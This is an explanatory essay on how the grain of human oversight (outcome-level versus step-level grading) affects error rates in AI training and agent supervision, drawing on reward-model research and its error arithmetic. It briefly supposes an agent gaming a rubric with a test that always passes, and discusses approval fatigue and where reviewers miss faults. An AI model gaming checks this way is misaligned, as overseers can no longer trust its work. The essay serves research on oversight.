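# When finer-grained human oversight makes AI supervision worse

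## Fine-grained and coarse oversight, and the case for finer detail

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch a system and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring consists of judgments in which someone looks at a thing the system has produced, or is about to do, and decides whether it is acceptable.

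A person can give one verdict on a finished piece of work, or a separate verdict on every step, sentence, line or action in it. The grain of oversight is the size of the unit each judgment covers. It is coarse when the unit is a whole answer or project, and fine when it is a single step or line. Many people assume that finer is better. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, a paper on feedback for image generators, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) call it "natural to expect" that more informative supervision will give better results.

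### One repair, four grains

Suppose a company has a billing program that charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month. It gives the repair to an AI agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and otherwise act on a computer. The agent takes 30 actions. It opens files, searches for the faulty calculation, runs tests, edits code and, at one point, runs a command that rewrites records in the customer database. When it stops, it has changed 400 lines of code. The company scores such repairs on 8 criteria, and there is one final result, which is whether the program now produces correct invoices.

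| Unit of judgment | Judgments per repair | What the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|
| The finished repair | 1 | Do customers now get correct invoices? |
| One criterion | 8 | Does the repair meet this requirement, for example that old invoices stay as they were? |
| One action | 30 | Was this command or edit sound? If it has not run yet, may it run? |
| One changed line | 400 | Is this line correct, and does the repair need it? |

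Outcome-level grading means giving one judgment on the finished result, and step-level grading means judging each intermediate step. Researchers usually call these outcome supervision and process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) treats the difference as one of resolution. Step-level data include a separate reward for each step (r₁, r₂ and so on), while outcome-level data include only their sum, R. For the billing repair, that is 30 rewards with step-level grading and one with outcome-level grading. A reviewer who grades the actions afterwards works from the trace, the record of the agent's steps, actions and stated reasons.

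Steps can be divided in different ways. The 30 actions could be grouped into five stages, for example, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe methods that score single tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time) and others that merge neighbouring steps. They also point out that a step's label can mean either that the step is correct in itself or that it makes a good final answer more likely. If the agent writes a flawless test for a part of the program unrelated to the fault, the step is correct but does almost nothing to make a good final answer more likely.

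The 8 criteria divide the work differently. They form an itemized rubric, a list of requirements that the reviewer scores one by one, whereas a holistic rating is a single overall score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of detail in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Feedback can be fine in density, with a judgment for every segment of the output, or fine in category, with a judgment for every type of error. A rubric is fine only in category, so the reviewer may have to look through all 400 lines to score one criterion, such as whether old invoices stay unchanged.

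### What grain is not

The grain of oversight is separate from the number of cases that people review. The company could read every changed line in one repair out of fifty, which is fine-grained oversight of a small sample, or give a yes or no to every repair, which is coarse oversight of everything. Finer grain and more cases both draw on the same labelling budget, the fixed amount of human time or money available for judgments. Suppose the budget covers 240 judgments and each uses an equal share of it, as Collins and colleagues also assume in their calculations. The company can then grade 240 repairs once each, 30 repairs on the 8 criteria, or 8 repairs action by action, but it cannot grade even one repair line by line.

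The timing of oversight is also separate from how detailed it is. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate, because nothing happens until the person says yes, and a veto window to a switch, because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Under their proposed test, review is in time if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long the wait, so a batch of repairs that sits overnight until someone signs it off passes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sort developers' oversight of coding agents by when it happens: control set up in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the work and review afterwards. Each of these can be coarse or fine. For example, approving the agent's plan for the billing repair is a coarse judgment made before the agent acts,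 while reading the 400 lines after it has finished is a fine-grained review.

The distinction between process and result causes more trouble, because the usual vocabulary confuses it with grain. The research organisation Ought argued for supervising process in *The spectrum* (2022). It defines supervising outcomes as optimising a system by how well it performs, and supervising process as asking whether each piece of the work is structurally the right thing to do. Ought's proposal depends on cutting long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so it combines process supervision with fine grain, but the two can be separated. A senior engineer can judge process coarsely by reading the whole trace of the billing repair and giving one verdict on whether the agent went about it sensibly. An accountant can judge the result finely by checking a thousand test invoices one at a time.

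Finally, the judge may be a person or a model, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes both. In Manual mode, the agent asks a person for permission before most file edits, commands and network connections. In auto mode, now the default for most interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions instead. Oversight can still happen one action at a time in auto mode, but no person is judging the actions for most of the run. An argument about human attention therefore does not necessarily apply to a model that checks the same 30 actions.

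### What the judgments are for

Human judgments enter the life of an AI system at two points, and a bad one does different damage at each.

During training, people grade or compare a model's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the score an output deserves. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher, as Wu and colleagues describe. An outcome reward model scores the whole output, and a process reward model scores each step. Jia and colleagues note that a process reward model can learn to score steps even if no one has graded individual steps. The reward model scores far more outputs than people review, so it can spread a reviewer's habitual mistakes. In this setting, oversight is worse when it produces a model that does its job less well.

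In deployment, a person's judgment directly affects what happens in the world, and it need not change the agent. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In the billing repair, the prompt might show the command that rewrites customer records, and the command would run only if the person approved it. Worse oversight here means that more harm gets through.

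In both settings, reviewers can miss a fault or raise a false alarm by rejecting something sound. A miss on the database command lets it corrupt records, while a false alarm delays a repair that customers need. In training, a miss rewards the agent for a bad step, and a false alarm teaches it to avoid a good one. Changing the level of detail in a review can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so calling a review method "more accurate" is incomplete without saying which errors it reduces.

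### The five premises

Jia and colleagues report a conventional wisdom that models learn less easily from outcome-level grades than from step-level ones, though they call the exact relationship between the two an open question. The general case for finer human judgment, in training or deployment, rests on five premises:

1. Small judgments are easier to get right than large ones.
2. The verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts.
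3. Errors in the small judgments cancel out.
4. The reviewer's attention does not fall as judgments multiply.
5. The AI system does not adapt to the checks.

If all five hold, splitting a judgment into smaller ones should improve it, and the only objection left is cost.

The most intuitive of these claims is that small judgments are easier. Wu and colleagues observe that people struggle to compare long outputs with different mixtures of faults. Suppose one repair stops the double charges but leaves the code a mess, and another is tidy but doesn't cover customers on annual plans. Two competent reviewers may disagree about which is better overall simply because they weigh the faults differently. They have much less room to disagree about whether a particular command deletes any records. Ought adds that for long tasks, such as forecasting over decades, evidence about the outcome is difficult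 or impossible to get, whereas people can assess a short piece of reasoning now.

An aggregation rule then has to combine the small verdicts into a large one. One such rule is "all must pass". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, score a mathematical solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they compute as the product of the steps' probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Their reasoning suits mathematics well because, without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

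Rubrics more often use a weighted average. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which each criterion scores 0 or 1 and the weighted total is divided by the sum of the positive weights. Passing easy criteria can then make up for failing a critical one. If the billing repair meets 7 of 8 equally weighted criteria, it scores 0.875, even if the failed criterion is the one that protects old invoices. Under "all must pass", it scores zero. The premise holds only if the rule fits the task and the parts contain everything that matters. Two edits can each be defensible and still conflict. If one rounds every item on an invoice and the other rounds only the total, the customer's bill may no longer add up.

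The hope that errors cancel comes from how averages work. If a reviewer makes n judgments whose errors are independent, similar in size and as often too harsh as too lenient, the typical error of their average is about 1/√n of the error in a single judgment. With 8 criteria, that is about 35 per cent. This figure depends on all three conditions. A reviewer who misunderstands how the company prorates a monthly fee will misjudge every line that depends on it, and in the same direction.

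The arithmetic also leaves out tiredness by counting the thirtieth judgment as equal in care to the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a dilemma in which a person who approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, but a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action as agents' chains of actions grow, and recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to risk and reversibility.

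The last premise concerns the system under review. Gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. If one of the 8 criteria asks for a new test that covers the double charge, the agent can satisfy a careless reviewer with a test that passes no matter what the program does. Writers disagree about whether finer checks make gaming harder. Ought favours supervising process partly because outcome measures encourage gaming, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are easier to hack if their designers specify them badly. Adding checks makes faults harder to hide, but it also gives the system more separate measures to game.

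### Finding the fault

Fine judgments also show where a fault lies, regardless of how they are combined. If the company knows only that the final result failed, the fault could be anywhere in 30 actions and 400 lines, but a negative verdict on action 17 gives it a place to look. Lightman and colleagues count this among the main reasons to grade steps. It matters for learning as well as for repair, because a single score at the end doesn't show which steps deserve the credit or the blame. Jia and colleagues add the case of a model that makes a mistake midway and still reaches the right answer. Step-level grades can single out that mistake, which an outcome-level grade would reward along with everything else.

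This benefit remains even if the individual judgments add up to a poor overall score, because a programmer can use a correct note on one line without calculating a total. But the note does have to be correct. If the reviewer blames action 17 for an error introduced at action 9, the programmer will look in the wrong place, and a model trained on that label will learn to avoid a sound step.

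## How errors add up when one verdict is built from many

Errors can cancel in an average, but they can't under an "all must pass" rule. One false alarm rejects the whole solution, even if the verdicts on all the other steps are correct.

### When every step must pass

Suppose a reviewer passes a solution only if every one of its n steps passes, and wrongly flags each sound step with probability a. If the reviewer's mistakes on different steps are independent, a flawless solution passes with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and 30 steps, that is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the reviewer rejects almost half of the flawless solutions.

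A solution with exactly one bad step, which the reviewer misses with probability m, passes only if the reviewer misses that step and raises no false alarm on the other n − 1 steps. Its chance of passing is therefore m(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. If the reviewer spots the bad step 70 per cent of the time, m is 0.3. When sound and faulty solutions are equally common, average accuracy is 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹, which falls as n grows towards 0.5, the accuracy of a coin flip.

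| Steps | Sound solutions accepted | Faulty solutions rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 82% | 75% | 78% |
| 30 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| 100 | 13% | 96% | 55% |

A second reviewer, who gives one verdict on the whole solution, is right 80 per cent of the time on both sound and faulty solutions. The step grader is slightly more accurate than this reviewer on solutions of up to 7 steps, slightly less accurate from 8, and 11 percentage points less accurate at 30. The step grader also rejects some faulty solutions for the wrong reason. At 30 steps, it misses the real fault but objects to a sound step in about 13 of every 100 faulty solutions.

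False alarms cause most of the errors. On 30-step solutions, a step grader who caught every bad step but kept the 2 per cent false-alarm rate would still average only 77 per cent accuracy. With the original 70 per cent detection rate, the grader would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent, or one wrong flag in 200 sound steps, to match the other reviewer. At the original error rates, forgiving a single flag lowers average accuracy to 61 per cent, because about two thirds of faulty solutions then pass, along with about 88 per cent of sound ones.

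The comparison favours the whole-solution judge in one respect, since it assumes the judge is 80 per cent accurate however long the solution gets. A person may well judge 30 steps at once less accurately than 5, and if the judge's accuracy falls below 69 per cent, the step grader is again the more accurate of the two. If nine in ten solutions are faulty, the two reviewers tie at 80 per cent, because the step grader rejects so many solutions. The step grader also lets through slightly fewer faulty solutions, 17 per cent against 20. With equal numbers of sound and faulty solutions, that small gain justifies the extra false alarms only if a miss is nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm.

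The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models a bowel-cancer test that correctly clears 98 per cent of healthy people. Among people with no tumours or precancerous growths at 50, about 18 per cent would get at least one false positive by 74 if tested every two years, and about 30 per cent if tested every year. For mammography, *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* reports false-positive rates of 1.4 to 4.1 per cent per visit and a cumulative rate of 18 per cent over ten visits. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that when reward models score reasoning steps, errors compound as the reasoning gets longer.

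The 55 per cent figure assumes that errors on different steps are independent, and the step grader can do better if they are correlated. A reviewer who misreads one symbol may wrongly flag six steps of one solution and none in the next ten solutions. The average false-alarm rate stays the same, but the false alarms fall in fewer solutions, so more of the sound ones pass. In the extreme case, where the reviewer flags either every step of a sound solution or none, 98 per cent of sound solutions pass.

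### Votes and shared mistakes

The labelling budget could instead pay for several judgments of the whole solution. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). If judging a whole solution takes as long as grading one step, three judgments take a tenth as long as grading 30 steps once. If it takes as long as grading all 30 steps, they take three times as long.

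Three step graders can also vote, and it matters a great deal when they do. If each grader applies "all must pass" alone and the three then vote on the final verdicts, accuracy at 30 steps is 75 per cent. If they vote on each step first, accuracy rises to 88 per cent. A false alarm then requires two graders to wrongly fail the same step, which cuts the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Errors can therefore cancel under fine-grained grading, but they have to do so before the rule combines the steps.

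All these gains require judges who make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models averaged about 68 per cent accuracy. Nine independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72 per cent, the same as its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

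Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling to express the loss. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step before voting raised the correlation and reduced the panel's total from 2.2 to 1.9. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions.

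With three judges, the loss of accuracy can be modest. Suppose they share a single verdict in a fraction ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest. Majority accuracy then falls from 90 per cent to 86 per cent at the models' correlation, and to 88 or 89 per cent at the correlations implied by Kohli's human figures. Kohli's panel lost far more accuracy than this model predicts, so the model is optimistic. The same formula applies when one reviewer's step scores are averaged. If 30 scores have errors correlated at 0.2, they carry about as much information as 4 independent scores.

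### What an average hides

Averaging the step scores prevents one false alarm from condemning a sound solution, but it can also hide a real error. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 per cent of the time. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but the probability that every step is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a single error ruins the result, almost two thirds of these solutions are worthless, even though their scores are typically only slightly below 100.

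Emadi also looked for this in 50 chains of reasoning that a language model wrote for grade-school mathematics problems, using an automatic check of the arithmetic in each step. Eight chains scored at least 80 per cent on their steps but ended in a wrong answer. Only two of the eight count against averaging. In the other six, every step passed because the check could not detect a problem set up wrongly or a wrong figure taken as the final answer, so the "all must pass" rule would have accepted them too. The second premise, that the verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts, fails in those six cases.

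Switching to the stricter rule during training can also leave a model with almost no signal that it is improving. Suppose a model gets each of 100 steps right 95 per cent of the time. If its step accuracy improves slightly, the probability that all the steps are correct rises only 0.95⁹⁹ times (about 0.6 per cent) as much as the expected number of correct steps. Emadi proposes training first on the number of correct steps, then giving more weight to fully correct solutions as the model improves.

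### How much a total can teach

Even if every step grade were correct, learning from step grades might have only a limited advantage over learning from totals. Jia and colleagues prove that, under one condition, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

They start with a set of N past attempts, each with H steps and one total score. The total is the sum of step rewards that nobody recorded. They fit a reward model whose step scores add up as closely as possible to the known totals, and use it to fill in the missing step grades. Any training method that needs step grades can then use the result. When this reward model predicts how well a new policy (a way of choosing actions) will do, its error is at most on the order of:

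H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here M is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. The number of attempts the guarantee requires is polynomial in the number of steps, meaning that the number of steps is raised to a fixed power and does not appear in an exponent. Doubling the number of steps while everything else stays the same still requires eight times as many attempts.

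The condition is coverage, measured by a number C. For each situation and action at each step, we divide how often the new policy gets there by how often the policy that produced the data did, and C is the largest of these ratios. A small C means that the data already contain plenty of examples of everything the new policy will meet, although not necessarily in the same sequence. For example, suppose each of 30 steps offers the same two options whatever came before, and the data come from choosing at random. A policy that always takes the first option makes each choice only twice as often as the random policy did, so C is 2. But its exact sequence of 30 choices appears in the data only about once in a billion attempts. Covering individual steps can be exponentially easier than covering whole sequences, and Jia and colleagues show that it is enough.

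This is surprising because a reward model could score step 3 too high and step 20 too low and still get the total right. The proof rules out large errors of this kind by relying on the fact that different beginnings often lead to the same situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation. If the errors in those beginnings varied widely, no single ending could cancel them all, and many totals would be wrong. Accurate totals therefore limit the errors before and after any situation that appears often in the data. Good coverage makes the new policy unlikely to reach situations that are rare in the data. Jia and colleagues infer that any advantage of step-level grading in practice probably comes from weaknesses in current training methods.

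The theorem covers learning from a fixed set of data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the near-equivalence to a learner that gathers its own data, again under a coverage condition. They also construct problems with only two steps where the near-equivalence fails. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of attempts that grows roughly with the square of d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, while a learner that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially in d. Each step's reward has a simple pattern that the learner can exploit, but adding the two rewards hides it.

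### How far back an outcome can reach

Emadi studies whether final outcomes can reveal that one particular early step was good or bad. Let Δ² measure how different the state of the work is after a good step and after a bad one. Later steps blur this difference, because some bad starts recover and some good starts go wrong. If at most a fraction η of the signal survives each later step, then at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of the signal from step t is left at the end of an H-step process. The number of outcomes needed to tell good from bad is roughly one divided by that quantity, so it grows exponentially with the distance to the end. With n outcomes available, the furthest step that they can say anything reliable about lies this many steps back:

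H_crit ≈ ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi calls this the critical horizon. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps when η is 0.9 and 32 when η is 0.7. More data help very little, since doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than 7 steps when η is 0.9. The limit matters much less if later steps are reliable. If no error can be repaired and each later step is right 99 per cent of the time, η is 0.99, and the horizon for the same million outcomes is more than 1,100 steps.

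When a process runs past the horizon, someone has to check the work partway through. Each check shortens the distance the signal must travel, so the longest stretch without a check determines the worst-case error. If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best, and m checks in a process of H steps leave a longest gap of H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. Emadi simulated a 20-step process with three checks. The worst-case error was 0.41 with checks after steps 5, 10 and 15, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 when they were bunched early, bunched late or placed at random. If some steps blur the signal more than others, the best method places each check as late as the remaining signal allows, which puts more checks where the signal fades fastest.

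One of Emadi's examples is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2. Test results from 10,000 finished wafers reach back about 48 stages, and adding one check at stage 25 brings every stage within range. Emadi prices a final test at $10 per wafer and an intermediate check at $50. With those prices, the paper's formula for the minimum budget gives the following.

| Intermediate checks | Longest gap (stages) | Fewest wafers needed | Lowest cost |
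|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13,700 | $137,000 |
| 1 | 25 | 236 | $14,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 21 | $4,400 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 | $4,600 |
| 49 (every stage) | 1 | 5 | $12,300 |

The first check saves the most by far, and checking every stage costs nearly three times as much as checking every tenth. These figures are lower limits that assume the checks are never wrong. Emadi shows that unreliable checks also lose some of the signal, so they have to be closer together. The number of checks has to rise almost in proportion to the number of stages to keep the number of outcomes from growing exponentially.

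### Why the two results differ

The two papers differ on coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if C stays manageable as the process gets longer. Emadi argues that deep reasoning doesn't meet this condition, because C can grow exponentially when each step may fail. Suppose a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and any error spoils everything after it. Only about one in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step problem would then be free of errors, so the data would contain almost no examples of the situations a better model would reach late in the process.

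Jia and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with language models. If the "situation" is the entire text so far, two different beginnings can never lead to the same situation, so covering steps becomes as hard as covering whole sequences. Emadi instead treats passages with the same meaning as one state. Different beginnings can then lead to the same state, which helps coverage, but this merging also causes the blurring that makes early steps hard to judge.

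The papers also have different goals. Jia and colleagues want a model that acts well, whereas Emadi wants a verdict on a single step. If a step's quality can barely be detected from outcomes, it also barely affects them. By Emadi's bound, when a million outcomes are only just enough to tell whether a step was good or bad, the difference changes the success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. For someone who cares only about today's success rate, leaving that step ungraded does very little harm. It may do more harm later, because an early error matters more once the later steps are reliable enough that the task would otherwise succeed.

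Some steps also matter regardless of the final result. In the billing repair, a command that corrupts old customer records does damage even if new invoices are correct, and checking those invoices won't reveal it.

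## Grading reasoning step by step

The arithmetic so far took the graders' error rates as given. The first premise, that small judgments are easier to get right than large ones, is a claim about those rates. Researchers have tested it mostly on mathematics, where written solutions already come in short lines and an answer key settles whether the result is right. The key also makes the comparison between outcome labels and step labels uneven. An outcome label in these experiments usually means that a program matched the final number against the key, which takes almost no effort, while a step label means that a person or a model read the step and judged it.

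### Two experiments in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained two versions of one language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The first learned to imitate full solutions that people had written. The second saw five worked examples and then learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. Imitation takes hundreds of tokens of human text per question, while the second method takes one to four.

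The two versions gave wrong final answers at almost the same rate, 22.3 per cent for imitation and 23.5 per cent for training on answers, but their reasoning differed much more. Human raters checked every step in a sample of solutions that had reached the right answer. They found at least one bad step in 11.4 per cent of the solutions from the version trained by imitation and 19.8 per cent of those from the version trained on answers. One of these flawed solutions includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" before reaching the correct answer of 12 face masks for two days.

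Reward models reduced both kinds of error. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem from the imitation-trained model and used a reward model to choose among them. The rate of wrong answers fell to 14.8 per cent with a reward model trained only on final answers (an outcome reward model) and to 14.1 per cent with one also trained on human step labels. Among the right-answer solutions, 4.4 and 3.5 per cent respectively still had a bad step. That difference is smaller than the raters' disagreement, since the 3.5 per cent becomes 0.5 if both raters must object to a solution and 6.5 if one objection is enough. A gap remained between the imitation-trained model and the version trained on answers. When an outcome reward model chose among solutions from the latter, 12.4 per cent of the right-answer solutions still had a bad step. That figure fell to 5.5 per cent only when Uesato and colleagues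 also used the reward model's scores, instead of the answer key, to train that version.

The outcome reward model also learned to judge individual steps, although it was not trained on step labels. Its scores partway through a solution matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer. Still, the result is a practical counterpart to the theorem of Jia and colleagues, in which totals contain most of the information a learner needs about steps.

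Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected them for about 75,000 and used MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. From 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the resulting process reward model picked one with the correct answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model. The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9 per cent against the outcome model's 63.8 per cent. Taking the most common answer scored 61.3 per cent.

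However, the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and randomly sampled, while the labellers had mostly seen wrong solutions that the current process model scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on smaller models, with their large process reward model standing in for the human labeller. It graded the same solutions in two ways, giving either a label for each step or one verdict, which was positive only if every step passed. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on the single verdict at every amount of data. Training on the single verdict also worked better than training on labels from an answer key.

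This is the cleanest evidence in favour of finer-grained grading, because the judge and the solutions stayed the same and only the level of detail changed. It doesn't test human oversight, though, because the judge was a single model that applied one standard throughout, which a group of people may not do.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier result to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels does about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which roughly matches what Uesato and colleagues found, but step labels do better as their number grows. Selecting convincing wrong solutions for labelling made each label about as useful as 2.6 random ones. These findings support step grading for anyone who can collect a great many labels and trusts them.

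### How reliably experts judge a step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) best shows what it takes to get trustworthy step labels. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions by 12 language models to problems from four sets, ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had passed an exam and a tutorial, had to identify the first faulty step or declare the solution sound. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues also gave them reference solutions.

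Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed. These and a few other exclusions removed about 30 per cent of the solutions, and the table covers the remaining 3,400.

| Problem set | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
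|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The counts of fourth and fifth opinions also show how often a single expert matched the final label. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, about 79 per cent of individual verdicts on faulty solutions matched it, as did about 92 per cent of those on sound solutions. The sound solutions averaged 7.4 steps, so an 8 per cent chance of a false alarm per solution is about 1.1 per cent per step. That is roughly half the rate assumed for the 30-step example in the previous section, but it would still lead one expert to reject about 29 per cent of flawless 30-step solutions. The real rate is probably higher, because these figures exclude the solutions that divided the experts most.

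Some of the disagreement is about where the error is. Three experts who all reject a solution but blame different lines count as disagreeing, while three who all accept it can't differ in this way. Agreement on whether a solution is faulty must therefore be at least as high as agreement on where the fault is, and could be much higher. The location is useful to someone repairing the solution, but if the aim is only to decide whether to accept it, asking for the location adds a harder question to one the experts could already answer.

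Raters in the grade-school experiment struggled to agree on whether a solution with the right final answer was sound throughout. They agreed more reliably on the first bad step in the training problems, which Uesato and colleagues had chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. There, two raters agreed 92 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the researchers had already dropped 4 of 21 raters for disagreeing with the others on the same problems. When the final answer was right and raters judged whether all the reasoning was sound, they agreed 87 per cent of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two raters giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

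People are good at finding a mistake when they know the final answer is wrong. They are much less consistent at deciding whether there is a mistake at all, which is what someone overseeing an AI system usually has to do. One rater failed a correct solution because of a blank line before the final answer.

A short step may still be hard to judge. Deciding whether line 12 of an Olympiad solution follows from line 11 can require understanding the whole problem, which is why experts who only had to spot errors still wanted a worked solution beside them. The premise that steps are easy to judge holds fairly well for grade-school problems, where each line is a multiplication or a sum, but weakens as problems get harder.

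### What counts as a step, and as a correct one

Layout mostly determines where one step ends and the next begins. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line so that they could do the same. In the solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected, some models put a paragraph break after every fragment and others ran several deductions together, so the researchers had another language model redraw the breaks before the experts began grading. The rate of false alarms per step therefore depends on where the breaks are placed.

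The definition of a correct step varies more between papers. Uesato and colleagues define a major mistake as a step that states something false or that the solver must undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues also told annotators to fail a step if its calculations are hard to verify. Zheng and colleagues include missing justifications among the possible errors. A step that jumps to a true result without showing the working passes under the first definition and probably fails under the second. Under the third, it depends on whether the annotator thinks the missing working was necessary. Two careful people could therefore label the step differently even if both understand the mathematics.

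Steps that follow an earlier mistake are the hardest to grade. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that wrongly finds x = 2 instead of 3, then does valid algebra with the 2. A grader must either reward later steps that cannot succeed or penalise valid algebra. Researchers mostly avoid this choice by grading only up to the first error. Uesato and colleagues instead label each step by whether the solution is correct so far, so they mark everything after the first error as incorrect.

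The convention of stopping at the first error suits solutions that never recover, but it works badly when a model tries an approach, reaches a contradiction and starts again, because the grader never gets to the correction.

### Four reward models in fourteen fields

Lee and colleagues asked whether step grading keeps its advantage outside mathematics. They compared four kinds of reward model: discriminative outcome and process models, which output a score directly, and generative outcome and process models, which write a critique and then give a verdict.

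For mathematics, they trained all four on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues published. The results matched the accepted view. Among the direct scorers, the process model beat the outcome model. The smallest outcome model did worse than a majority vote among the candidate answers. The models that wrote critiques beat the direct scorers, and the critique model that gave a single verdict did slightly better than the one that graded steps.

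The next test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, psychology, history, engineering and health. Five language models each wrote 16 solutions per question, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which it picked a correct solution.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Direct, outcome | Direct, step | Critique, outcome | Critique, step |
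|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

With direct scoring, step labels lose their advantage. With critiques, a single verdict beats step labels in every row, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. Lee and colleagues call the critique-writing step model uncompetitive, which is a little harsh because it beats both direct scorers in the last two rows. On separate tests of graduate science, medicine and law, the critique with a single verdict again came first or level with the best.

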